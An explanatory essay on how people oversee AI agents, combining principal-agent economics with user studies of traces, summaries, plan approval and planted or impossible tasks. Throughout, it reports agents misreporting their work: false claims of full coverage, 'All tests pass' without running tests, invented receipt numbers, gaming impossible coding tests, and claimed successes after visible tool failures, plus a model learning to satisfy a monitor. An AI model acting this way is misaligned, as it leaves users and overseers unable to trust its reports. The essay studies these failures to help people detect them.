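Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) makes an optimistic argument about withheld information. If a worker can keep quiet but can't lie, and the principal knows this, the principal should assume the worst about anything the worker leaves out. A worker with anything better than the worst news will therefore want to reveal it.

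If five bookkeepers have matched 200, 190, 180, 170 and 160 receipts and none of them reports a number, the owner expects the average, 180, from each. The two who matched more than that have a reason to report their numbers. The owner then expects 170 from the three who are still silent, so the one with 180 reports too. The average of the remaining two is 165, so the one with 170 also reports. Only the bookkeeper with 160 has nothing to gain by reporting, and the owner can work out that number anyway.

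The argument depends on conditions that AI agents and their users often don't meet:

- **The worker can't lie.** An agent can write "all 200 matched" whatever it found.
- **The worker has the information.** An agent that never counted the missing receipts has no number to withhold.
- **Speaking costs nothing.** A short report may leave something out just to be short.
- **The reader notices the omission.** A non-expert may not know that a security review should list the files the reviewer opened.

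The first condition matters most. In OverclaimBench, 409 incomplete reviews came with a false claim of full coverage, while 366 reviews were complete. Even if all 366 had also come with that claim, more than half of the claims (409 of 775) would have been false. A reader who treated silence as bad news would have been right to worry about the 213 reviews that left a gap unmentioned, but would have been reassured by the 409 false claims.

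Distrusting silence is still sensible. Milgrom's argument for it fails when an explicit statement is no more reliable than silence, so the owner needs statements that would be easy to disprove if they were false. "All 200 matched" is hard to test, but the owner can easily check a link to each receipt.

### An agent has no wage to lose

The owner can refuse to pay a bookkeeper, or warn other shops about them. An AI agent has no wage or career, and the closest thing it has to a reward is its training, which the developer normally finishes before the owner's job begins. Holmström points out that a tiny chance of being checked can make a worker behave if the check is precise and the penalty is harsh enough. The owner has no such penalty for an AI agent, so a spot check helps only if it finds something or teaches the owner how reliable the agent is. Someone used to managing people may therefore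 expect too much from occasional checks.

Users might influence later models through their ratings. But a user who believes a false report will rate it highly, which could make the problem worse.

The economic models also usually assume that the worker and the principal want different things. Eisenhardt argues that if their goals are the same, the worker will do what the principal wants even when unmonitored. Users can't safely assume this of an AI agent, even a well-meaning one, because many false reports seem to be claims the agent never checked. They have to allow for mistakes as well as conflicting goals.

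In other respects, agents are easier to supervise than people. Holmström observed in his 1979 paper that watching everything a worker does is usually impossible or far too expensive, but software can record every search an agent makes and every cell it edits. The shop owner's main problem is then that the record is too long or too technical to use, which again makes the agent's work more like a credence good.

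Holmström explains that comparing workers who face the same conditions helps a principal separate effort from luck. Few shops would pay two bookkeepers to match the same receipts, but an owner could easily and cheaply have an agent do it twice. If one run finds 180 receipts and the other finds 200, at least one run is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because two runs of the same model may make the same mistake. Some work, such as placing an order or emailing suppliers, can't be repeated safely.

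People normally get better at judging a worker the longer they work with them, but this may be less true of an AI agent, because a developer can replace the underlying model overnight and what the user learned about the old one may no longer apply.

Close supervision can also backfire with people. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, describes an experiment in which principals could either require a minimum contribution from a worker or leave the amount up to the worker. Most workers contributed less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those workers saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

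There is no good reason to expect an AI agent to resent being logged. Holmström and Milgrom's argument about measured work suggests a closer parallel to the way monitoring can backfire with people. If a developer trains a model to satisfy a monitor, whatever the monitor can see becomes the measured part of the job, and the model may learn to make that part look good. A shop owner who reads the log and opens some receipts after the agent has finished creates no such pressure, so checking closely won't make that job any worse.

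## Where checking fails: an experiment with hidden defects

Checking an agent's finished work can't make it worse, but the check may miss a fault. Nobody can measure how often that happens in real jobs, because nobody knows how many faults they contained, so Dissanayake and colleagues planted the faults themselves. All their participants had at least basic programming skills, so the results apply only loosely to a shop owner with 200 receipts. But the researchers followed each check from start to finish, so they could see where it went wrong.

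They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times they had accepted its work without looking closely. Some did this on purpose when little was at stake. Others noticed only afterward, including one who said that an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Another pointed out that even a long exchange with an AI can be mindless if the user only replies "yes", "no" or "fix this".

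### Six tasks, four of them faulty

In the experiment, 36 people aged 19 to 35 each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The tasks resembled parts of a gym's booking system, such as working out what each member owes or who attended which class. Participants asked the agent for code, which it wrote straight into the file. They could then read the code, change it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it.

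Participants had to get the code past automatic checks before they could hand in a task. The instructions told them that these checks covered only basic functions and that code could pass without meeting every requirement.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it passed the checks despite a silent defect, and in the remaining two it visibly failed them. Participants did one task of each type, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did three more tasks, with the types in the same order.

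One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%) and left it in place in the other 43.

### How 43 defects got through

| How far the participant got | Cases that got this far | Cases that ended here with the defect in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the required automatic checks | 71 | 6 |
| Did some further check | 65 | 23 |
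| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 | 5 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 4 |
| Fixed it | 26 | – |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code.

Participants rarely missed a defect because they didn't bother to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than the experiment required, and only six of the 43 misses came from relying on the automatic checks alone. The most common cause, behind 23 misses, was checking too generally to reveal anything, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

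Choosing what to check was the weakest step. Only 62% of the cases with a further check included a relevant one, whereas 86–88% of cases made it through each later step. One participant who chose well noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, although the task required the code to ignore case. When the participant tried mixed-case input, the code failed.

More surprisingly, in five cases the participant produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant.

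### A sensible test that can't find the fault

In the billing task, the code had to turn a list of transactions into a total for each gym member. Approved charges count toward the total, refunds reduce it, and canceled charges don't count. The defective code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. Some made-up amounts show which tests would reveal this:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
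|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a canceled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

The test with the canceled charge is a good idea because it covers a real requirement that the code could easily have got wrong. But the faulty code passes it just as the correct code would, so the participant learns nothing about refunds and may come away more confident. A test has to include a refund to expose the defect. A refund equal to the charge gives the clearest result, because the member obviously owes nothing.

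The shop owner could make a similar mistake by checking that no receipt number appears twice. That would catch an agent that had used one receipt for several lines, but not one that had invented 20 different numbers.

Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, and nine of 12 participants fixed its defect. In the hardest, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room into one block of time, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. One of 12 participants fixed that defect. In another task, anyone who attended two classes was missing from the second class's list, and three of 12 participants fixed it.

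Results ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose and isn't a general rate at which people catch faults. Billing may have been easier because everyone knows what a refund should do, while back-to-back classes are a special case that people have to think of. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Confident either way

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they answered 4 or 5. Average confidence was slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they hadn't (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second), but the difference was too small to help someone decide whether to check again.

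Participants' confidence didn't match the difficulty of the task either. It averaged 4.08 on the back-to-back classes, where 11 of 12 participants failed, and 3.83 on a task where half succeeded. Seeing their first-round results didn't make participants much less confident, even though they had missed most of the silent defects.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a larger group of 86 Python programmers. They read short AI-written statements about what a piece of code should produce and judged whether each one was right. They judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident about both, at roughly 4 out of 5. Poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation.

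People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide than their confidence, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 16 participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Someone who always gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more thorough than someone who always gave low ones. Asking "Did I check this more carefully than usual?" may therefore be more useful than asking "Am I sure?" But the participants rated themselves after finishing, and finding a defect could itself make someone feel thorough.

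Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a defect and testing the repair also take time, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects.

Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), probably because they were reading and thinking. The researchers recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably showed whether someone was about to miss a defect, so software would have little basis for using these measures to warn inattentive users.

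### Skill helps, but experience with agents doesn't

The six beginners fixed 16.7% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39.1%, and even the seven advanced programmers fixed only 57.1%. The trend is plausible, but the beginner and advanced groups are tiny. With two silent defects per person, one more fix among the beginners would have raised their figure by about eight percentage points.

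People who often delegated long tasks to AI did no better than people who seldom did. This suggests that using agents a lot may not be enough to make someone a good supervisor. One possible explanation is that users rarely find out about silent failures, so they can't learn from them.

The participants in this experiment did find out, because the researchers showed them their results after three tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35):

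| Silent-defect cases | Before feedback (36) | After feedback (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Some further check | 33 | 32 |
| Relevant check | 18 | 22 |
| Revealing evidence | 15 | 20 |
| Defect recognized | 11 | 19 |
| Defect fixed, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants were no more likely to do a further check after the feedback, but they made better use of what they found. Before the feedback, they recognized the defect in 11 of the 15 cases where they had evidence that revealed it. Afterward, they did so in 19 of 20. The improvements in recognizing and fixing defects were statistically clear, but the improvements in choosing relevant checks and producing revealing evidence could be due to chance.

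One participant, surprised to have failed a task, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. That may be why an odd result that looked harmless in the first round looked like a defect in the second. However, every participant got feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice on three tasks. Outside the experiment, a user such as a shop owner doesn't normally get a list of the errors they missed.

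### After a failure, and after one success

A visible failure is the closest thing to feedback that most users get. In this experiment, encountering one made little difference overall to whether participants fixed silent defects. They fixed 38.9% of those that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. The comparison is imperfect because half of the "before" cases were in the second round, when participants had already dealt with a visible failure in the first.

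The timing seemed to matter more. When the silent defect came directly after the visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people look harder, and that a single success may be enough to reassure them. This fits the older research on complacency. If they are right, a user who catches an agent in a mistake could go back to skimming its reports within days.

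The evidence is weak, though. The 11 cases came from six people, and the two groups didn't all face the same tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result only suggestive. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 40% of 35 cases is 14 but the two groups account for only 13.

If the extra scrutiny had simply worn off, participants should have gone back to fixing about 39% of defects, their rate before a visible failure. Instead they fixed 9%. Perhaps a success right after a failure is especially reassuring because it suggests that the problem is over. With six participants, chance is at least as good an explanation.

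In a much larger experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that drew diagrams and got 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. But people who use an AI less don't necessarily check it more carefully, and someone who stops delegating for a week may be no better at finding its mistakes when they start again.

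### Planted faults and natural ones

Several features of the experiment probably made participants better at noticing defects than an ordinary user would be. They could program, they knew the automatic checks were incomplete, and they wore glasses that recorded where they looked. Four of their six tasks contained a defect, whereas people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Other features had the opposite effect. The researchers chose defects that would slip past the checks, and nothing important depended on the code. One participant admitted making less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes".

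The most obvious objection is that the defects were artificial. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) instead used a mistake that agents tend to make on their own. Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company had 30 minutes to use an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left. Without guidance, an agent tends to make up a rule, for example that people who work long evenings are likely to leave, and then "predict" the result from the same working hours. The model looks over 90% accurate, but that figure only measures how well it reproduces the agent's rule.

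Fifteen participants produced a working model, and 11 of the models had this fault. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although Ma and colleagues classed four of them as experts. Two participants had agents check the work. One had the agents criticize each other, and the other asked whether everything required was there. Both ended up with complete work but missed the fault. Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand tended to be more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but that trust was not clearly related to the quality of their work.

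The 11 misses out of 11 aren't comparable with the 43 out of 71. These 11 participants had half an hour for a task that the company gives job applicants several days to do, and they had to build something rather than look for faults. The study does show that every participant can miss a fault that nobody planted.

### People who don't program

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) provides better evidence on non-experts. Its ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each read eight AI analyses of a fictional TV company's sales, written in plain language with the code hidden, and listed anything that seemed wrong or missing.

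Virk and Liu did a lot to make their ten participants careful. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Even so, participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all ten overlooked some that could have led to bad decisions.

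Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. In one analysis, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. In another, it looked for the causes of sudden sales peaks without considering holidays. Most participants missed that, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales. Participants were generally better at spotting a wrong step in the description than at noticing an omission, which is a problem when an agent leaves its failures out of its report.

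This was a small survey with a 2024 model, and the participants judged written analyses instead of supervising an agent. People seem to do better when they can repeat the work themselves. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), 14 people checked a web agent's answers to everyday questions. Half of the answers were wrong. For example, when asked to find the cheapest apartment in Detroit, the agent had searched in the wrong town. Using the agent's log and links to its sources, participants found the right answer in 17 of the 28 cases where the agent was wrong, often by redoing the search in their own browser.

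That is better than most of the other results, but these people knew their job was to verify the answers, and they still failed on 11 of 28. The shop owner can also repeat the agent's work, one receipt at a time, and knows which suppliers the shop uses. The marketing professionals had useful knowledge too, but most didn't think to apply it.

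## Whether action logs and summaries help users find errors

A trace is meant to help users find errors by following what an agent did, even when they don't know where its work might be wrong. Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent from Microsoft, has a fairly typical trace. It shows the agent's plan, a line of text describing each action and the reason for it, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots taken along the way. A trace like this would show the shop owner 20 searches that found no receipt.

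The relevant steps can be hard to find in a log. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 96 runs by web agents and judged that only three of the twelve steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. The rest included scrolling, loading pages and abandoned searches. Twelve steps are tedious to read but manageable. If the shop owner's agent took three steps per receipt, the log would have 600.

A summary is short enough to read, but it leaves out most of the steps, and the error may be in one of those. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their action logs in more than 5,000 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

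Leaving out some actions isn't a fault in itself, since no readable report could mention all 59. But reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete when the developer later had to change the agent's work, so an incomplete report is hardly a warning sign. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass," but the log showed that it had searched the test files without running any tests.

Users leave most of a full trace unread, so they can miss the evidence of an error it contains. They do read shorter versions, but these may omit that evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in three studies using Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents, so the results probably overstate how well the average user would do.

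### A trip to the aquarium

In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three jobs at once and could step in whenever they liked. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two.

Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. The most common problem, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

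The agent also had to make choices that the request didn't cover. For example, the aquarium has separate prices for Washington State residents, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The log could also be wrong. One participant ordering food from a restaurant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

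The other jobs went better, with errors in one of nine pizza orders and five of ten recipe lists. Participants were new to Magentic-UI and busy with several jobs, as the researchers intended. The study shows what people miss when they are multitasking, and they might have caught more with their full attention. Most said they would want to use an agent while multitasking, but they complained that the trace was repetitive and hard to get back into after looking away.

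### Three shorter views

The second study tested three ways of condensing the trace. Participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, looked at answers the agent had already produced and judged whether each was correct. They had the full trace next to one of these views:

- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows showing the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short written justification of the answer, with phrases that linked to screenshots.
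- **Specification:** a checklist of what a correct answer required, and a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying a museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

| View | Right verdict when the agent was wrong | Right verdict when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

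People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." But an agent can follow sensible steps and get one of them wrong. A flowchart of the shop owner's job would look just as sensible for the receipts the agent invented as for the real ones.

Screenshots also gave some participants false reassurance, leading them to accept a wrong answer because they could see evidence supporting it. Some participants didn't open all of the screenshots.

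The specification lists what the answer needs rather than what the agent did, so a missing piece appears as an unchecked item. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two views projected confidence "when there really wasn't any".

The list of assumptions helped by pointing out choices that participants might not have known about. Six participants praised it, and two of them used it to find errors. It also seems especially promising for non-experts, because any user can tell whether "assumes you don't live in Washington" is true, while judging whether an agent searched a website properly takes some skill.

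The ranking of the three views is uncertain, though. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, and each view was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have had easier errors. Participants also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Some complained that it was disconnected from the context of the agent's actions.

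The researchers also wrote all three views by hand. If the trace incorrectly listed a requirement as met, the researchers checked it off, so the checklist could repeat the error. A real product would need software to identify the assumptions, which may be difficult. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for part of this problem. The benchmark tests whether automated monitors can find important choices that an agent made without showing the user.

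### Faster and surer, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it uncertain, or a red X if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant part of the trace, with the key text and images highlighted.

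Twelve new participants compared this design with the original trace. Each judged four answers with each version, two right and two wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the versions and tasks. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With the new design, participants were faster when they correctly recognized a wrong answer (*g* = −0.65). Their overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18), but when they missed an error, they were more confident that they were right (*g* = 0.85).

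The published averages make it possible to work out the number of answers in each group:

| | Original trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

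Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either version. Accuracy rose slightly only because they accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the original trace.

The change in confidence is more worrying. People who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one when they used the original trace, but about equally sure when they used the new design. Doubt can prompt users to check an answer again, and it seems to have disappeared among those who accepted wrong answers. The green check marks may be part of the reason. One participant said that with a check mark, "it just seems like it's 100% confident".

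The sample was small, so all of these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero. The interval for confidence after a missed error, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The interval for accuracy, −0.52 to 0.94, is consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement. Participants could also redo the agent's search themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the two designs.

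However, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among 14 participants, half of whom came from fields outside computing and engineering. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages that the agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's filters still applied and the evidence highlighted. When participants reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL, compared with 168 using the ordinary log and links. Their confidence also rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. But when the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

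*From Watching to Steering* (2026) is more encouraging. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about traces from real sessions, which tested whether they could understand a trace, locate errors and identify their causes. They did better and were faster with a redesigned display called VibeTrace than with a coding tool's plain log. But someone who is asked to locate an error already knows that there is one. A better display may therefore help users track down a problem they already suspect, but do little for users who don't suspect one.

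### Watching it happen

A user can also watch the agent while it works, when there is still time to stop it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with manipulative designs, such as a preselected checkbox for sharing the user's data. An agent that leaves the box checked can complete a purchase but also agree to data sharing the user never asked for.

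The 22 participants, recruited through social media and word of mouth, did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. Each of the 16 tasks contained a different manipulative design. On ten tasks, supervised agents avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone did. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper's text gives 14 improvements, which matches its results only if the four ties are included.) Some gains were large. For example, people working alone avoided a preselected box 33% of the time, compared with 80% for those supervising the agent.

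This comparison doesn't show how much the supervisors contributed, because it doesn't include an unsupervised agent. In a separate test without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. The supervised runs had their lowest success rates on those same five, between 25% and 82%, compared with over 90% on each of the others. So the agent may account for much of the success in the supervised runs, and most of the failures happened on tasks where it had left the decision to a person.

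Watching also had drawbacks. Participants tended to look only at what the agent was doing. Four said they paid attention only to the product it had selected, and two looked only at the browser tab it had opened. One participant, who hadn't seen the other options, said afterward, "The AI agent clicked one for me." Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves.

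The screen layout made this worse by showing the agent's text on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Someone trying to work out whether the agent picked a product because it was cheapest has less attention for the small print.

Participants watched recordings, which they could pause or skip. They often avoided a manipulation without recognizing it, because they abandoned the task when the agent did something unexpected. This was sensible, but it caused them no inconvenience in the experiment. At home, they would have had to buy the product themselves or start again, so they might have been more inclined to let the agent carry on.

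### Approving the plan first

A user can review an agent's plan before it starts instead of following its every move. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 participants use four forms of oversight on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the forms based on planning, but participants using those forms weren't correspondingly better at correcting the problematic actions that did appear on screen. Whether participants stepped in also depended on whether they recognized that their judgment was needed at that moment.

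Even the preventive benefit depends on whether the user can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They were a much larger and more ordinary group than a dozen technology employees. Participants used an agent for six everyday jobs, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card bill, and only some could edit the agent's plan.

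People's trust in the agent's plan matched its actual quality only about half the time, whether or not they could edit it. One plan looked fine but put two currency exchanges in a single step. The agent carried out only one action per step, so it would skip one of the exchanges. More than 80% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it.

Editing had mixed effects on the results:

- It rescued a few of the currency exchanges. Nobody succeeded with the original plan, while 10–13% of those who could edit it did.
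- It damaged good plans. The plan for the alarm was already perfect, and the success rate fell from about 92% to 78% among people who were able to change it.
- It made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time, and participants had to edit plans in an awkward format of numbered steps. Current agents probably write better plans and need less help with them. But a user may still approve a plan because it sounds plausible, which is much the same reason participants in the second Magentic-UI study accepted a flowchart.

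An agent can also make mistakes while carrying out a correct plan. For a trip to Japan, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The plan was correct, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed the error. Only about 5% of participants who left the agent to carry out the plan got the right result, compared with about 22% of those who reviewed each action as it came up.

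Approving a plan could even make a false report more convincing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Part of this pattern comes from their measure, because a report can't score as closer to the plan than to the log if every planned step appears in the log in the right order. They also compared only broad types of action, such as reading a file or running a command. Still, when agents departed furthest from their plans, the reports usually scored closer to the plan. A user who remembers approving that plan will find the report familiar and may take this as a sign that the work went as agreed.

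### When users change their minds

People miss many errors when they review agents' work, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that review will remain necessary even if agents improve, because users' criteria change as they see results, in ways they couldn't have included in the original request. In their first study, people added items to a food order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format once they had the list they had requested. When one restaurant's website had technical problems, a participant decided to compare several restaurants instead.

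Other choices come up only when the agent reaches a particular web page. The aquarium's website has a box for Washington residents to check, and Magentic-UI consistently left it unchecked. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. Even a more capable agent couldn't tell from the request where the family lives, though it might ask.

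Sometimes there is no single right answer. Aquarium ticket prices vary by day, and the three participants who noticed that the youth price was an estimate disagreed about how to do the calculation. Their suggestions were to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices.

This is a good argument for showing users the result and the choices behind it, but a weaker one for giving them a long trace, because a family can say where it lives without reading every click the agent made. It also makes deviations harder to define, since an agent can follow the request exactly and still produce something the user no longer wants.

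Flexible criteria carry their own risk because users may lower their standards to fit whatever the agent delivers. One participant asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, got five of the six, and decided that five was "probably good enough". That is a reasonable decision, but users can make it only if they notice that the sixth is missing.

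## Checks a user can make without expertise

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Anyone who knows that a website lists six tuna appetizers can tell that a list of five is incomplete, even if they couldn't have searched the site better. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives the example of a sudoku, which can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Scientific American describes an author planning a book tour through many cities. Finding a route within the budget may be very hard, but confirming one only requires checking that it includes every city and adding up the fares.

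Comparing a trip's total price with a budget shows only whether the trip is affordable. Confirming that it is the cheapest possible trip could be as hard as finding the cheapest trip in the first place. Users can sometimes avoid this problem by asking for something they can check, such as a trip under $5,000.

Other tasks take longer to check than to do. An agent can write an essay full of factual claims in a minute, but looking them all up might take an afternoon. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" covers several different problems, and a reader of that post adds that tasks that are merely laborious to check belong in a separate group. The 200 receipts are laborious to check because there are so many of them, though each row is easy. The tax treatment of a van is hard to check because the owner could study the answer all day and still not know whether it was right.

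### Looking at the result

The simplest check is to look at the result itself instead of rereading the agent's report. A user can check their bank statement for a refund, or call the hotel to confirm a request. This takes a minute or two and catches work that never happened, such as the quiet-room request that the hotel agent claimed to have made.

Checking the result misses anything outside the place where the user looks. Agents sometimes make changes nobody asked for, so it is also worth looking at sent mail, the trash folder and recent payments. Checking the result also misses a bad method that happened to produce an acceptable result. If the agent entered receipts in a spreadsheet, the user has to open the receipt behind a number, not just the spreadsheet.

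Before the agent starts, the user can also write down what would count as done. The shop owner might write: "Every row has either a receipt I can open or the word MISSING. The receipts and MISSING rows add up to 200. Nothing in the mailbox has changed." Writing this list takes a few minutes. Checking the work against it exposes a shortcut that fills the column without meeting the conditions, and having it in writing makes it harder for the owner to decide afterward that 180 is good enough. The list can't cover conditions the owner didn't think of. The owner also has to check each condition personally, since an agent that overclaims can report that every condition is met.

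### Items with a known answer

The owner could note the numbers on five receipts in advance and compare them with what the agent enters. This catches mistakes that run through the whole job, such as copying order numbers instead of receipt numbers. A mismatch is hard to dismiss because the owner already knows the right answer. The owner does have to spend time finding the five receipts.

But an agent that invents numbers only when it can't find a receipt will get all five right, because the owner has just shown that those receipts can be found. Known items are more useful if they resemble the difficult ones, such as a blurred photo or a supplier that bills under another name.

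An item with no answer is an even better check. Suppose the owner paid $14 at a parking machine that printed no receipt. If the agent enters a receipt number for that line, it invented the number or took it from another purchase. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), which tests coding agents on impossible jobs, explains that when a task has no valid solution, any reported success must come from a shortcut. The owner needs no technical skill to read the result, and the test takes almost no effort if the expense sheet already contains such a line.

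Developers use similar tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of a system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, describes 500 prompts with missing material, such as an attachment. *Section 4a* of the same summary reports that Claude Mythos Preview gamed the tests on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when its instructions warned against it.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created 1,036 impossible tasks by removing tools that three strong models had all needed for a job. They told nine models to judge first whether each task was feasible, and to stop if it wasn't. On average, GPT-5.5 carried on 23.5% of the time, and the worst model did so 73.9% of the time. These figures don't measure false reports, but an agent can't report that a task is impossible if it hasn't recognized that it is.

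Even so, people who reviewed a sample of these tasks found that about 6% were not clearly impossible. The parking company might have emailed a receipt, so the owner should check for one before concluding that the agent made it up.

Passing the test is only modest evidence of honesty, partly because the wording of the request matters. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models requests in which a tool had already visibly failed. Without special instructions about reporting, 22.8% of replies claimed a success that hadn't happened. In the three models tested first, such claims were close to zero when the request was neutral, but reached 85% when it forced the model to choose an answer. The scenarios differed as well as the wording, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agent that admits in a chat that a receipt is missing might make up the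 amount when filling in a form that requires a number in every cell, so the test should resemble the real job as closely as possible.

An agent can also easily pass a test with one planted line by luck. If it invents a number for one missing receipt in four, it has a 75% chance of passing with one such line and a 42% chance with three. A user would need 11 lines to catch it 95% of the time, and more if the agent tends to treat all the lines in a job the same way.

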